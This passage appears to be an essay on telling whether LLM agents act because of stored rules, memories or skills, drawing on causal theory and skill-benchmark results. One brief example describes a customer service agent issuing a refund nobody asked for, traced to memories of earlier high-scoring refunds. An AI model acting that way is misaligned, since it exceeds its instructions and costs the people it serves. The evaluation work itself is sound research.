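# How to tell whether an LLM agent followed a stored rule or would have acted the same way without it

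## Agents that act with stored rules, and why success does not show a rule was used

An LLM agent is a program that gives a large language model (LLM) a task and lets it issue commands, for example to search a website, edit a file or run a test. Many agents also use written advice stored outside the model, such as lessons from earlier tasks or a company's written procedures. For each new task, some of this advice is added to the model's input text. If the agent then does what the advice recommends, it may be because of the advice, or the agent may have done the same thing without it. Both cases can leave identical records, and most evaluations of agents only count how many tasks succeed.

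### How an agent works

The agent works in a loop. Its input starts with the task and a first observation, such as a list of the files in a project. The model writes an action. The harness, which is ordinary software around the model, carries out the action and adds the result to the input as a new observation. The model then receives the updated input and writes its next action. The loop ends when the agent reports that the task is finished or reaches a step limit. The recorded sequence of inputs, reasoning, actions and observations from one run is called its trajectory.

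Nothing in this loop changes the model itself. What the agent gains from past experience, it gains through text, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, set out in a formula:

$$y = \pi_\theta([x;\ M^{raw}(x);\ M^{cond}(x)])$$

Here $x$ is the task, $\pi_\theta$ is the model with its fixed parameters $\theta$, and $y$ is the output. $M^{raw}(x)$ is the raw records of past runs that the system retrieved for this task, and $M^{cond}(x)$ is the condensed lessons. The brackets mean that the software joins the texts end to end. (In the paper's experiments, the raw records influenced agents more than the condensed rules did.) A stored rule is text outside the model that says what to do and usually when, so it can affect the agent's behaviour only by becoming part of the input. The input also contains the task description, the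 tool instructions and every earlier observation, and the model draws on what it learned in training as well. Any of these could have prompted the same action.

### What agents store

*ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early agent that reuses raw records of its past runs. The agent practises on training tasks, retries the ones it fails, and keeps the trajectories. For a new task, the software finds the successful runs with the most similar task descriptions and pastes them into the input as examples to imitate.

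ExpeL also writes rules, using a language model to compare failed runs with successful ones. The model may add a rule, edit one, or vote an existing one up or down. A new rule starts with a count of two. Upvotes and edits raise the count, downvotes lower it, and a rule is deleted when its count reaches zero. The model judges rules by reading the runs, and no vote depends on rerunning a task without the rule. In a text simulation of household chores, the ExpeL agent (on GPT-3.5) looked for a pan on the stove burners first, while a plain agent tried drawers, countertops and cabinets. The researchers attributed this to a rule about considering an item's nature and typical usage. That is plausible, but the agent's input also included successful past runs, and a run in which the agent found a pan on a burner would have taught it the same thing.

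*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) discards the raw records and keeps only condensed lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a short body. After every task, a model judges without an answer key whether the attempt succeeded, then extracts strategies from apparent successes and warnings from apparent failures. For the next task, the software retrieves the most similar past experiences and adds their lessons to the system instruction, the text that tells the model how to behave. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, success on WebArena's web-browsing tasks rose from 40.5% without memory to 48.8% with it. This comparison measures the effect of the whole memory, so it does not show which lessons, if any, changed a particular action.

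A skill is a folder that an agent can load for a task. It contains a file of procedures named SKILL.md and sometimes scripts. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* introduced the format in October 2025, and the company made it an open standard that December. At startup, the model's input includes only the name and description of each installed skill. If the model treats a skill as relevant to the task, it opens the full SKILL.md and may then open other files mentioned there. In ExpeL and ReasoningBank, by contrast, the software inserts the text automatically.

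Skills have spread quickly. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million public ones in spring 2026, with some duplicates across sources. According to *SkillBuffBench* (2026), every major harness now ships skills, but almost all measurements of their benefit come from tests in which somebody hand-picked the right skill for the task. The format's website, Agent Skills, says that once a skill is loaded, "The agent follows the instructions", but whether it does needs to be tested.

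### A rule about database migrations

We will use an invented example throughout. A coding agent has the stored rule "if a change touches a database migration, run the schema check before the tests". A migration is a script that alters the structure of a database, for example by adding a column, and the schema check compares the resulting structure with what the rest of the program requires. An engineer runs the agent on such changes 100 times with the rule in its input and 100 times without it. The agent runs the check before the tests in 90 of the runs with the rule and 72 of the runs without it.

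The agent did as the rule says in nine out of ten runs with the rule, but it also ran the check first in most runs without it. Looking only at the runs with the rule would therefore probably make the rule seem more effective than it is. The runs without it reflect the agent's generic competence, meaning what it can do with its model, tools and task description when the stored rule is absent. Perhaps the practice was common in its training data, or the project's files hint at it. If the counts are taken at face value, the rule adds 18 such runs in every 100, but an engineer can't tell from the order of the commands which of the 90 trajectories the rule influenced.

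Completing the task also does not show that the agent followed a rule. An agent can skip a check that the rule requires and still produce a correct migration or pass the tests.

### From storage to use

A stored rule improves a result only if several steps succeed. The store has to contain the rule, and the system has to retrieve it for the task and deliver it, meaning put its text into the model's input. The model then has to take in the text, the agent has to act on it, and the action has to improve the result. The task can still succeed when any of these steps fails, because the model may manage without the rule.

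GPT-5.5 in the OpenHands harness solved 51.5% of Li and colleagues' tasks with no skills installed, even though a relevant skill existed for every task.

Retrieval failures are common and easy to miss if only task scores are checked. In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) kept the relevant skills installed and added irrelevant ones. With 1,000 irrelevant skills, three open-weight models (GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5) loaded 27.4% of the relevant skills, down from 73.6%, and in about half of the runs they loaded nothing. The share of tasks they solved at least once in three attempts fell less, from 51.6% to 38.6%. On a smaller set of 37 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 went from loading 81.3% of the relevant skills to 30.9%, while its score fell from 64.9% to 62.2%, a difference of one task. The open-weight models could recognise most of the relevant skills, picking out 73.9%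 when asked only to choose from the full list without doing the task.

*Skill-Use* (2026) reports a similar pattern in libraries of 10 to 30 skills, where in most failures the agent called no skill rather than the wrong one. In *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026), which tested agents that look for flaws in blockchain programs, agents loaded skills in anywhere from none to all of 40 audits, depending on the setup, and only GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness loaded them consistently. An agent is more likely to miss a skill when a job needs several. *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026), the plan for a study of 20,400 trials that has no results yet, calculates that if an agent loads each of four skills independently with probability 0.6, and never makes up for an omission, it loads all four with probability $0.6^4$, or about 13%.

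Even when the right rule is retrieved, a length limit can cut it short before it reaches the agent. In *Delivered, Not Used*, Xu, Li and Xu (2026) examined 8,000 runs of a coding agent with memory and distinguished full deliveries from clipped ones. If the migration rule were cut after its first clause, the agent would receive a condition but no instruction, yet it might well run the schema check anyway.

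Reading is the least clearly defined step. An agent's log shows when it opened a skill file, but once the text is in the input, no later event marks when the model took it into account. The agent may mention the text, but this is weak evidence that it used the skill. Li and colleagues saw agents in some harnesses acknowledge a skill's content and then proceed without invoking it.

Guidance that reaches an agent may also have no effect on what it does, or the wrong effect. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 528 runs of GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro with skills, and found that the agent misapplied or ignored the guidance in 10.0% of them. In the runs that Xu and colleagues studied, agents did not use most of the entries delivered to them. In another experiment, with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Jiang and colleagues enlarged the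 pool of available skills from 5 to 100. Among the skills that the agents used, the share that belonged to the task fell from 29.6% to 3.3%, yet task success went from 36.4% to 39.3%. The agents opened many skills at a time and often had the right one among them, so the fall is less dramatic than it looks. Still, it fits the researchers' conclusion that invoking exactly the right skill is neither sufficient nor necessary for success.

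An agent can act on a rule and benefit from it but still fail the task. Xu and colleagues counted 383 runs in which a memory entry helped the agent, and 89 of those failed. Of 16 runs in which an entry did harm, 5 passed. A language model judged help and harm by reading the trajectories, so its judgements describe what appeared to happen in each run and don't measure how the same run would have gone without the entry.

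### What depends on the answer

Money is the plainest reason to care. The agent in that study ran on OpenAI's gpt-6-luna and solved 73.0% of 500 software tasks with no memory. With each of four memory configurations its success rate stayed within 0.4 percentage points of that figure, while the cost per task rose by between 8.8% and 293%. A buyer who saw only the agent with memory, solving almost three quarters of its tasks, could easily credit the memory. (Equal averages do not prove that the memory did nothing, since it could have helped in some runs and hurt in others.)

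Whoever maintains a store also has to decide which rules to keep. MemGovern, one of the memory systems that Xu and colleagues tested, supplies cards distilled from discussions and code changes on GitHub. Ten of its deliveries did harm, and two cards accounted for seven of them, so those two are obvious candidates for deletion or repair. It is harder to decide whether to keep the migration rule, which takes up room in the input and adds perhaps 18 checks per 100 runs. Those checks are worth the room if missing one can bring down a production database, but not if it only means a minute of rework. If a newer model ran the check 95 times in 100 without the rule, the rule could add little.

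A company may want to cite the rule as a control when an auditor asks how it prevents bad migrations. Compliance in 90 of 100 runs is weak evidence that the rule works as one. If most of that compliance comes from the model's default behavior, rewriting the rule may have little effect, and compliance may change a lot when the company replaces the model, even if it keeps the same rule.

Blaming a rule for a failure also requires evidence that the agent used it. In one run that Xu and colleagues describe, a skill written for a different bug sent the agent into the wrong component of Sphinx, a tool that generates documentation. The agent spent several steps there before it ruled the component out and repaired the right file. Making the skill more accurate would not have helped, because the agent had followed a skill that did not fit the task. Of the 16 harmful entries in the study, the available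 evidence contradicted only 3, and 5 others were irrelevant guidance that the agent followed. An error can also match a rule without being caused by it. In that case, whoever wrote the rule is blamed for the model's default behavior, and deleting the rule does not remove the error.

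## Acting in line with a rule and acting because of it

In the migration example, the agent ran the schema check first in 72 of the 100 runs without the rule. Those 72 runs match the rule as well as the 90 runs with the rule in which the agent also checked first. Matching a rule is different from acting because of it, a distinction the philosopher W. V. Quine drew in 1970 in a dispute about grammar.

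### Fitting and guiding

In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, Quine (1970) imagined two schools in Denmark that teach boys English from different grammar books. The books' rules differ but pick out the same sentences as correct, and the boys all end up sounding alike. Both sets of rules fit every boy's speech, meaning they describe it accurately, but each set guides only the boys who learned from it, because guiding "is a matter of cause and effect". Both sets also fit the speech of native English speakers, but neither guides them, apart from some remnants of what they learned at school.

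Conformity is what Quine calls fitting. For a rule of the form "if C, do B", a run conforms when C holds and the agent does B, whatever the reason. Runs where C does not hold are excluded because the agent cannot break the rule in them, so including them would inflate the count. Guidance means that the agent does B because of what the rule says. Conformity can't even show which rule guided the agent, since the 90 runs fit "always run the schema check before the tests" equally well.

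An agent without the rule resembles Quine's native speaker, and giving it the rule is like handing that speaker a grammar book. This case is harder to judge than the Danish one.

Quine added the requirement that a person guided by a rule must know the rule and be able to state it. This is little help with an LLM agent, because a model with the migration rule in its input can copy it out. It could do so in all 100 of those runs, including the 10 in which it did not run the check first. Agents can also know a rule and fail to carry it out. In *ICLWorld*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents invented rules for computer tasks and for a simulated robot. GPT-6 Astra answered 98% of the questions about the robot rules correctly but completed only 20% of the robot tasks. The difficulty of controlling the robot probably explains much of the gap, but a correct answer about a rule is still not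 enough to predict what the agent will do.

The requirement may also be too strict, because an agent might be unable to quote a rule that its plan is based on. Some harnesses delete old text from the input during a long task. When Xu and colleagues traced the use of memory entries, they kept crediting an entry for later actions even after its text had been deleted, because the agent could still act on what it had read.

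Quine was criticizing the linguist Noam Chomsky, who held that native speakers follow rules they cannot state. Quine objected that if two grammars allow the same sentences, one cannot tell from those sentences which grammar a speaker implicitly follows. The evidence would have to come from how the speaker is disposed to behave in other observable circumstances. King writes in *Quine and Chomsky* that Chomsky is generally thought to have answered this objection, but King disagrees. Most of this dispute does not arise for an agent's stored rule, because the rule is text that an engineer can delete.

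### The rule effect

Let $p_1$ be the probability that the agent does B when the rule is in its input, and $p_0$ the probability that it does B when the rule is absent and everything else is the same. The rule effect is

$$p_1 - p_0$$

Treating the counts in the example as probabilities gives a difference of 0.90 − 0.72 = 0.18. A negative difference means the rule makes the behaviour less likely.

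The definition uses probabilities because an agent can act differently each time it attempts the same task. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026), a review of how researchers evaluate tools and skills, lists three sources of this variation: random sampling of the model's output, the servers that run the model, and the environment. One rerun without the rule therefore gives a very imprecise estimate of $p_0$.

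Zhang points out that a skill's name and description can change what an agent does even if the agent never opens the skill. So if an engineer deletes the body of a migration skill but leaves the description "how to run schema checks on migrations", the rule is not fully absent.

The effect also depends on which behaviour one measures. *SkillCycle* (2026) tested a rule for simulated household chores in which the agent must put two objects of the same kind somewhere. For single actions, the comparison takes the average log probability of the action's tokens (the word fragments a model produces) with the rule and subtracts the same average without it. The rule raised this average by 0.147 for putting a mug in a cabinet, making each token about 16% more probable on average, and lowered it by 0.092 for putting a bottle of soap in the bin. On whole tasks, the agent succeeded in 15 control runs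 but only 9 of the paired runs with the rule. In one failed run, it put a tissue box on the coffee table and immediately took it back. A language model that reviewed the evidence decided to drop the rule. That seems right to me if the goal is to finish the task, but the rule had still made some correct actions more likely.

### What the rates show about a single run

Suppose an auditor picks one of the 90 conforming runs and asks whether the agent ran the check because of the rule. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of causation*, define a quantity for questions like this, the probability of necessity (PN). It is the probability that the effect would not have happened without the cause, given that both did happen:

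$$PN = P(Y_{x'} = \text{false} \mid X = \text{true},\ Y = \text{true})$$

Here $X$ is the presence of the rule, $Y$ is the check, and $Y_{x'}$ is what the agent would have done without the rule. Nobody can observe this directly, because a run happens either with the rule or without it. But if the engineer decides at random which runs get the rule, the two rates limit what PN can be:

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}\right) \le PN \le \min\left(1,\ \frac{1 - p_0}{p_1}\right)$$

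With rates of 0.90 and 0.72, PN lies between 0.20 and about 0.31, which means the rule was necessary in 18 to 28 of the 90 runs. To show where this range comes from, the table sorts 100 runs by what the agent would have done in each condition, in two ways that both fit the observed rates.

| What the agent would do | If the rule never prevents the check | If the rule prevents it as often as possible |
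|---|---|---|
| Check with or without the rule | 72 | 62 |
| Check only with the rule | 18 | 28 |
| Check only without the rule | 0 | 10 |
| Never check | 10 | 0 |

Both columns give 90 checks with the rule and 72 without it. Tian and Pearl show that PN is exactly the lower bound, 0.20, if the rule never prevents the check. But even a rule that asks for the check could sometimes prevent it. An agent that usually runs the check out of habit might read the rule, decide that a small change does not "touch" a migration, and skip the check.

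Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held a defendant responsible when an exposure more than doubles the risk of an injury, since PN must then be above one half. The migration rule multiplies the rate of checks by only 1.25, and even the upper bound on PN is well below one half. Without more evidence about the run the auditor picked, the best guess is that the agent would have run the check anyway. If $p_0$ were 0.02, PN would be at least 0.98, so rules that require unusual behaviour make better tests.

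Sometimes the two rates do not narrow PN at all. If $p_1$ and $p_0$ are both 0.5, PN could be anything from 0 to 1, because the rule might cause the check in half of the runs and prevent it in the other half.

The bounds also depend on assigning the rule to runs at random. In everyday use, a memory system retrieves the migration rule for tasks that look like migrations, and the same features of the task may prompt the agent to run the check. Comparing runs with and without the retrieved rule would therefore mix the rule's effect with the task's. Tian and Pearl give a correction, but it requires knowing how often the agent would run the check if the rule were withheld.

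An engineer might do better by replaying the same run with the same random draws. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) describes a method that treats the randomness in a model's choice of words as hidden noise, infers noise that could have produced the observed text, and reuses that noise after a change to the model. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) uses the same kind of noise and illustrates what it implies. If a model picks token A when the odds favour A by 60 to 40, the replay would also give A if the odds were 70 to 30.

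That assumption about the noise is plausible, but the observed frequencies cannot confirm it. A single random number between 0 and 1 might decide whether the agent runs the check. In one possible mechanism, the agent runs it when the number is below 0.90 with the rule and below 0.72 without it, which produces the table's first column. In another, the agent runs it when the number is below 0.90 with the rule and above 0.28 without it, which produces the second. Both mechanisms give rates of 90% with the rule and 72% without it, so no number of ordinary runs could tell them apart.

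The philosopher David Lewis proposed a weaker requirement for causes that work by chance, which is that the event would have been much less likely without the cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the example of a bomb wired to a Geiger counter. Somebody turns a dial that makes an explosion more likely, and the bomb goes off. Turning the dial was a cause, even though the bomb might have exploded anyway. By this standard, the answer is the same for all 90 runs, assuming they began from the same input. The rule raised the chance of a check from 0.72 to 0.90, though people can argue about whether 0.72 is "much" lower. An engineer can use counts to support the claim that the rule raised the chance of a check, but needs more evidence to claim that the rule was necessary in a particular run.

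### When two sources give the same instruction

Suppose the project's README also tells developers to run the schema check before the tests, and the agent has both the README and the stored rule in its input. If an engineer deletes either text, the agent still follows the other. Philosophers call this overdetermination. A counterfactual test that deletes only one text at a time therefore finds no effect of either, although deleting both might make the check much rarer.

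Halpern and Pearl (2000), in *Causes and Explanations*, give an example with the same structure, in which two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest and either match would be enough to start the fire. Their definition of an actual cause has three conditions. The cause and the effect must both have happened. The effect must depend on the cause, either in the actual circumstances or in altered ones that leave the causal process intact. The cause must contain nothing superfluous. The first match is a cause because the fire would have depended on it if the second arsonist had not dropped a match, and the same argument applies to the second match. Likewise, the stored rule and the README are both causes of the check.

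Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, later tightened the second condition. The test may now hold other facts fixed only as they actually were:

$$[X \leftarrow x',\ W \leftarrow w]\ \neg\varphi$$

This says that if we change $X$ to $x'$ while keeping the facts $W$ at their actual values $w$, the effect $\varphi$ does not happen. Since the README was in fact present, the test may not remove it to expose the rule's influence. On this version the two texts together are the cause of the check and each is only part of it, though how to divide the credit between them is a separate problem. Lewis thought that such symmetrical cases produce no clear intuitions, but an engineer can know that deleting one text is safe and deleting both is not without settling which texts count as causes.

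The theories are more useful when one source guides the agent before it reaches another. For example, an agent might read the stored rule at the start and never open the README, though it would have opened it if it had not known what to do. In Halpern's example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. To show that Suzy's throw was the cause, Halpern holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, so the bottle stays whole if Suzy does not throw.

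To test this, the engineer removes the rule and also blocks the README, because the agent did not open it in the original run. If the agent then checks less often, the rule was contributing to the checks, and removing the rule alone would have hidden that effect.

These verdicts depend on which facts the analyst chooses to represent. Halpern shows that adding variables for how the forest fire came about, such as whether one source or both started it, can make each part of a cause count as a cause by itself. Halpern and Pearl regard this dependence as a strength because it shifts the debate to which description of the situation is better. Andreas and Guenther (2022) maintain that even sophisticated counterfactual accounts fail on some cases. They instead set aside the information that the effect occurred and check whether the effect follows from the cause.

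Another response is to measure sufficiency as well as necessity. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores each sentence in an influential part of an agent's history in two ways. The "drop" score is the fall in the log probability of the agent's action when the sentence is removed. The "hold" score compares the action's log probability given that sentence alone with its log probability given the full history. Two identical instructions could both have drop scores near zero and still have high hold scores. The paper adds the two scores, which would keep duplicates from scoring near zero but makes it harder to tell whether a sentence was needed or would have been enough on its own.

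### A reminder of something the agent already knew

Suppose a model can explain what a schema check is and recommends one whenever someone asks how to handle a migration. Without the stored rule, it still skips the check in 28 of 100 runs, going straight from the edit to the tests. The rule gives the model no new information, but the model's competence alone may not explain why it runs the check when the rule is present.

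The agent was able to run the check in both groups of runs, so its competence does not explain why it ran the check more often in one group. In Halpern and Pearl's second version of the arson story, the forest burns only if both matches are lit, so each match is clearly a cause. In the 18 to 28 runs where the rule was necessary, the agent's knowledge and the rule are like those two matches. The agent would have skipped the check without the rule, but it could act on such a brief reminder only because it already knew how to run the check.

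The rule can cause the agent to run the check even if the model already knew what the rule says. The rule is not the cause in runs where the agent would have run the check anyway, which is true of the remaining 62 to 72 runs.

A reminder is hard to detect in a recorded trajectory because the action looks the same whether or not the reminder prompted it. Xu and colleagues told their judge to be cautious about general advice, such as inspecting code or running tests, since agents do these things in ordinary work. A memory entry gets credit if the agent uses a specific fact or instruction that no earlier source gave for the same purpose, says that it is acting on the entry, or abandons its previous direction for the entry's right after receiving it. These criteria guard against crediting memory for the agent's habits, but they probably miss some reminders that worked, because an agent that was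 reminded to run the tests may show none of these signs. They can also credit an entry wrongly when an agent cites the rule before a check that it would have run anyway.

### Rules that the agent rejects or misreads

The stored rule might be out of date, so that the schema check now fails on every new database. An agent that reads the rule, inspects the check's script and finds the problem would sensibly skip the check. Its run would not conform to the rule, but the rule would still have changed what it did, since it might never have opened the script otherwise. Xu and colleagues count an entry as potentially beneficial when it prompts an investigation that disproves the entry's own proposal, provided the agent uses the finding. An engineer who measured only compliance would miss that benefit, and should also compare how often the agent inspects the script with and without the rule.

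An agent that misreads a stored rule can still pass the counterfactual test. Suppose the rule requires a check when a change "touches a database migration", but the agent reads this as "touches any code that uses the database". When a change includes a migration, the agent runs the check, and it would not have done so without the rule. The run passes because the action conforms to the rule and the rule caused it, even though the agent was following a different rule from the one in the store.

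The mistake shows up when a change involves the database but no migration, and the agent runs the check anyway. Quine similarly asked for circumstances in which two grammar rules that agree on the cases seen so far would lead to different behaviour.

The rule's wording may also hardly matter. Any extra text in the input might make the agent proceed more carefully, and Zhang notes that a longer context can change an agent's behaviour even when the system selected the right material. The rule would then affect the agent's behaviour, but not through its content. A replacement control tests for this by substituting an unrelated rule of the same length. Suppose the agent ran the check in 80 of 100 runs with the unrelated rule. Then 8 of the 18 extra checks would come from the presence of extra text and 10 from the migration rule's content. Kawakami and Tian (2024), in *Mediation Analysis for Probabilities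 of Causation*, make a similar division for individual cases, measuring whether a cause was necessary and sufficient through one causal pathway or another.

### Supplying information and triggering an ability

Some rules contain information the agent could not work out for itself. In the ICLWorld tests by Liu and colleagues, the agent has to follow arbitrary conventions, such as a particular letter case for a notification or a particular order for stacking objects. The agent could already type in any letter case, but without the rule it could not know which one the user wanted. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 82% of the computer tasks with written rules and at most 8% without them. By Tian and Pearl's lower bound, at least about nine in ten of the successes with rules would not have happened without them.

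Other rules trigger something the agent already knows how to do. Qian and colleagues describe a customer service agent that issues a refund when the customer has only asked for an update on a delayed parcel. They trace the refund to a stored memory of earlier refunds that had earned high scores.

The size of the rule's effect doesn't show whether the rule reminds the agent of something it already knows or gives it new information. An agent may know about schema checks but almost never run them, perhaps because they are slow, and a reminder could then have as large an effect as a rule that supplies new facts. A better test is to ask the model, without the rule, what it should do before testing a migration. If it names the schema check, the rule probably works as a reminder. If it doesn't, the rule may be supplying information, although the model might still give the answer if the question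 were worded differently.

Many rules both prompt an action and supply information needed to carry it out. "If a change touches a migration, run the script check_schema.sh before the tests" reminds the agent to check the migration and gives the name of the script to use. The reminder may become unnecessary while the name remains useful, because a newer model that always checks migrations would still have to find out which script to run.

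## Runs with and without the stored knowledge

Most published experiments measure the rule effect for only one behaviour, passing the task. Researchers run the agent on each task with and without some stored knowledge, then compare the scores. This is a good way to find out whether a skill is worth installing, but it is weaker evidence about whether the agent followed the skill.

### The four outcomes of a pair

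Paired runs use the same task, files, model and harness, and differ only in whether the agent has the stored knowledge. If every run either passes or fails, a pair has four possible outcomes. The agent can pass both times or fail both times. The task counts as rescued if the agent passes only with the stored knowledge, and as harmed if it passes only without it.

With $b$ rescued tasks and $c$ harmed tasks among $n$, the effect on the pass rate is

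$$\frac{b - c}{n}$$

This equals the pass rate with skills minus the pass rate without them, because pairs with two identical outcomes cancel out.

Pairing removes differences in difficulty between tasks, which would otherwise hide the effect of most skills. It does not remove chance, so labeling a pair "rescued" or "harmed" describes its outcome but doesn't prove that the skill caused it.

### Large gains on SkillsBench

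The first version of SkillsBench, which Li and colleagues published in February 2026, reports results on 84 tasks from 11 professional domains. A test script checks whether each attempt passes. Agents attempted the tasks under three conditions: with no skills, with curated skills that human contributors supplied for the task, and with skills the agent wrote for itself before starting. The experiment covered seven combinations of model and harness, including GPT-5.2 in Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code.

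Curated skills raised the average pass rate by 16.2 percentage points, from about 24% to about 41%. The gain was 51.9 points in healthcare and 4.5 in software engineering. Li and colleagues attribute the variation between domains to training data, which covers software work better than specialised clinical or manufacturing procedures. They may be right, but *SkillsBench Review*, a critique of the first version, points out that the healthcare domain contained only two tasks, so its figure is uncertain. Skills lowered the pass rate on 16 of the 84 tasks, by 39.3 points in the worst case.

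With self-written skills, the pass rate fell by an average of 1.3 points across the five combinations that supported this condition. A model can hardly write down information it lacks, so a self-written skill can work only as a reminder. This result suggests that the curated skills helped mainly by supplying information.

In version 1.1, from June 2026, one session wrote the skills for a fresh session to use, and pass rates fell 8.1 to 11.5 points below the runs with no skills. Li and colleagues read a small sample of the trajectories. In 10 of the 12 from Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never listed, read or mentioned the skills, so their content can't explain how those runs ended. In another case, the agent used its own skill, which wrongly stated that a 3D scan was in millimetres, and submitted a mass that was off by a factor of about a thousand. (The maintainers later changed the test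 to also accept the millimetre reading, so the same answer might now pass.) It is still unclear how much a self-written skill would help an agent that reliably opened it.

Version 1.1 gives almost the same average gain from curated skills as before. On 87 tasks and 18 combinations of mostly newer models and harnesses, the pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 points. The tasks also changed, so the similar average is less reassuring than it looks. *SkillRevise*, a method for improving skills, used an earlier set of 86 tasks. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) reports that version 1.1 shares only 79 of them, some with altered instructions, skills or environments. Results for individual domains and tasks changed more than the average. Software engineering now gains 11.6 points. Skills still lower the pass rate on 13 tasks, but the largest drop is only 7.4 points.

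### How far the average reaches

A gain of 16 or 17 points overstates what a typical skill adds. SkillsBench excludes tasks that agents can solve without guidance and tasks on which skills make no measurable difference, and it uses skills from the top quarter of its own quality scale. These choices are sensible for a test of skill use, but they raise the average gain.

The skills also fit the tasks unusually well. *SkillsBench Review* found that the contributors who wrote the tasks had also submitted the skills. One skill for analysing hedge fund filings had a script for comparing the second and third quarters of 2025, the same quarters the task used. The benchmark's rules forbid skills from containing the answer, and this one did not. In practice, though, an agent would usually have to find a skill written for a related problem, so the critique treats 16.2 points as a possible upper bound.

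Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for that view in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*. For the 23 tasks that come with a single skill, they replaced that skill with the public marketplace skill that Claude Opus 4.6 ranked most relevant. GPT-5.5 in Codex gained 13.0 points from the benchmark's skills but only 5.8 from the marketplace ones. DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the OpenClaw harness gained 15.9 points from the benchmark's skills and 11.6 from the marketplace ones. Qwen3.5-27B in the OpenCode harness gained 1.4 points with the benchmark's skills and lost 2.9 with the marketplace ones, though these differences amount to one or two runs out of 69.

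*SkillBuffBench* describes a plan to measure this gap directly but has no results yet. The plan is to compare agents given no skill, a hand-picked skill, or a library of skills to choose from, each with and without memory from earlier work.

### Small average effects in software engineering

*SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from skills instead of tasks, matching each of 98 public software skills with a real GitHub project. A language model read each skill and wrote ten programming assignments that should exercise it, along with automated checks. An agent attempted every assignment once with the skill and once without it in each of four setups: GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi-K2.6 in Codex, and Kimi-K2.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code. In the runs with the skill, a command loaded the whole skill document at the start, so the agent was certain to receive it.

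Across 3,920 pairs, the average share of checks passed went from 76.6% to 76.9%. The two runs had identical results in 69.2% of the pairs. Han and colleagues found no statistically significant effect for 92 of the 98 skills, while four skills helped and two did harm. Some of these six results may be due to chance, because at the 5% threshold they used, nearly five of the 98 skills could appear to have an effect even if none did.

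Two of the six have stronger support. A skill for configuring programs with the Viper library raised the average score by 17.7 points. All 40 runs with the skill used the library, compared with 20 of the 40 runs without the skill. The other, a skill on asynchronous programming in Python, lowered the score by 17.0 points on average and by at least 16 in each of the four setups.

Several differences could explain why the average gain is so much smaller than in SkillsBench. Han and colleagues did not limit the assignments to ones that need a skill, and the agents passed more than three quarters of the checks without one. Each assignment also listed its acceptance criteria, which may have given the agent some of the guidance that a skill would otherwise supply. The finding of "no significant effect" is weak, because the study tested each skill on only ten assignments and ran each assignment once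 per condition.

In one of the failures, the assignment asked for four automation files in a folder named `ci/`, but the skill's template for this type of file put it in `.github/workflows/`. Without the skill, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the assignment and passed all 16 checks. With the skill, it moved the files to a folder under `.github/workflows/`, and 14 checks failed. The wrong location matches the skill and conflicts with the task, so it is hard to explain unless the agent was following the template. A rescued task rarely gives such clear evidence, because a competent agent would also produce a correct solution without the skill.

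### The same skills with different agents

Cheng and colleagues also ran all 87 SkillsBench tasks with three models in each of three harnesses. The benchmark's skills raised the average pass rate in all nine combinations, by between 4.6 and 19.5 points. On 32 tasks, however, the same skills raised the pass rate in some combinations and lowered it in others. Each condition had only three runs per task, so chance probably accounts for some of these reversals.

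An exam-scheduling task shows how a reversal can happen. The task allows any method, but its skills favour integer programming, an exact and often slow way of optimising a schedule. DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Codex passed all three runs without the skills, using a simpler search in at least one of them. With the skills, it timed out in all three. GPT-5.5, also in Codex, passed all three runs with the same skills. In one of those runs its solver stopped, and GPT-5.5 switched to a simpler method.

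In such cases, it matters how timeouts are scored. The release page, BenchFlow's *SkillsBench v1.1*, computes official scores only from runs that did not time out. That method would drop DeepSeek's three failures from the comparison, even though the skills probably caused them. In their own analysis, Li and colleagues count a timeout as a failure only if no completed run can replace it. The choice does not always matter. Han and colleagues score timeouts as zero, and leaving out the nine affected pairs changed their average effect by only 0.02 points.

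Cheng and colleagues compare paired runs with and without skills, but only the prompt for the runs with skills includes a request to consult and use them. The gains therefore combine the effect of the skills' content with the effect of that request.

### Comparing tasks with and without retrieval

If the prompt doesn't tell the agent to use its skills, the agent will ignore them in some runs. In SkillsBench version 1.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenHands opened a relevant skill in 54.0% of the runs where it could, and passed 68.7% of those. The published totals imply that it passed about 34% of the rest. Opening a skill may not have caused this difference, because the agent decided when to open one and may have done so mostly on tasks that it would have passed anyway.

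Cho and Park (2026), in *Skill Following*, show how misleading it can be to compare runs with and without the stored knowledge. In an invented example, an agent attempts 200 tasks both with and without a skill library. When it has the library, it retrieves a skill on 80 of the tasks.

| | Skill retrieved | No skill retrieved | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass both times | 50 | 70 | 120 |
| Rescued | 10 | 6 | 16 |
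| Harmed | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| Fail both times | 6 | 42 | 48 |
| **Total tasks** | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Pass rate without the library | 80% | 60% | 68% |
| Pass rate with the library | 75% | 63.3% | 68% |

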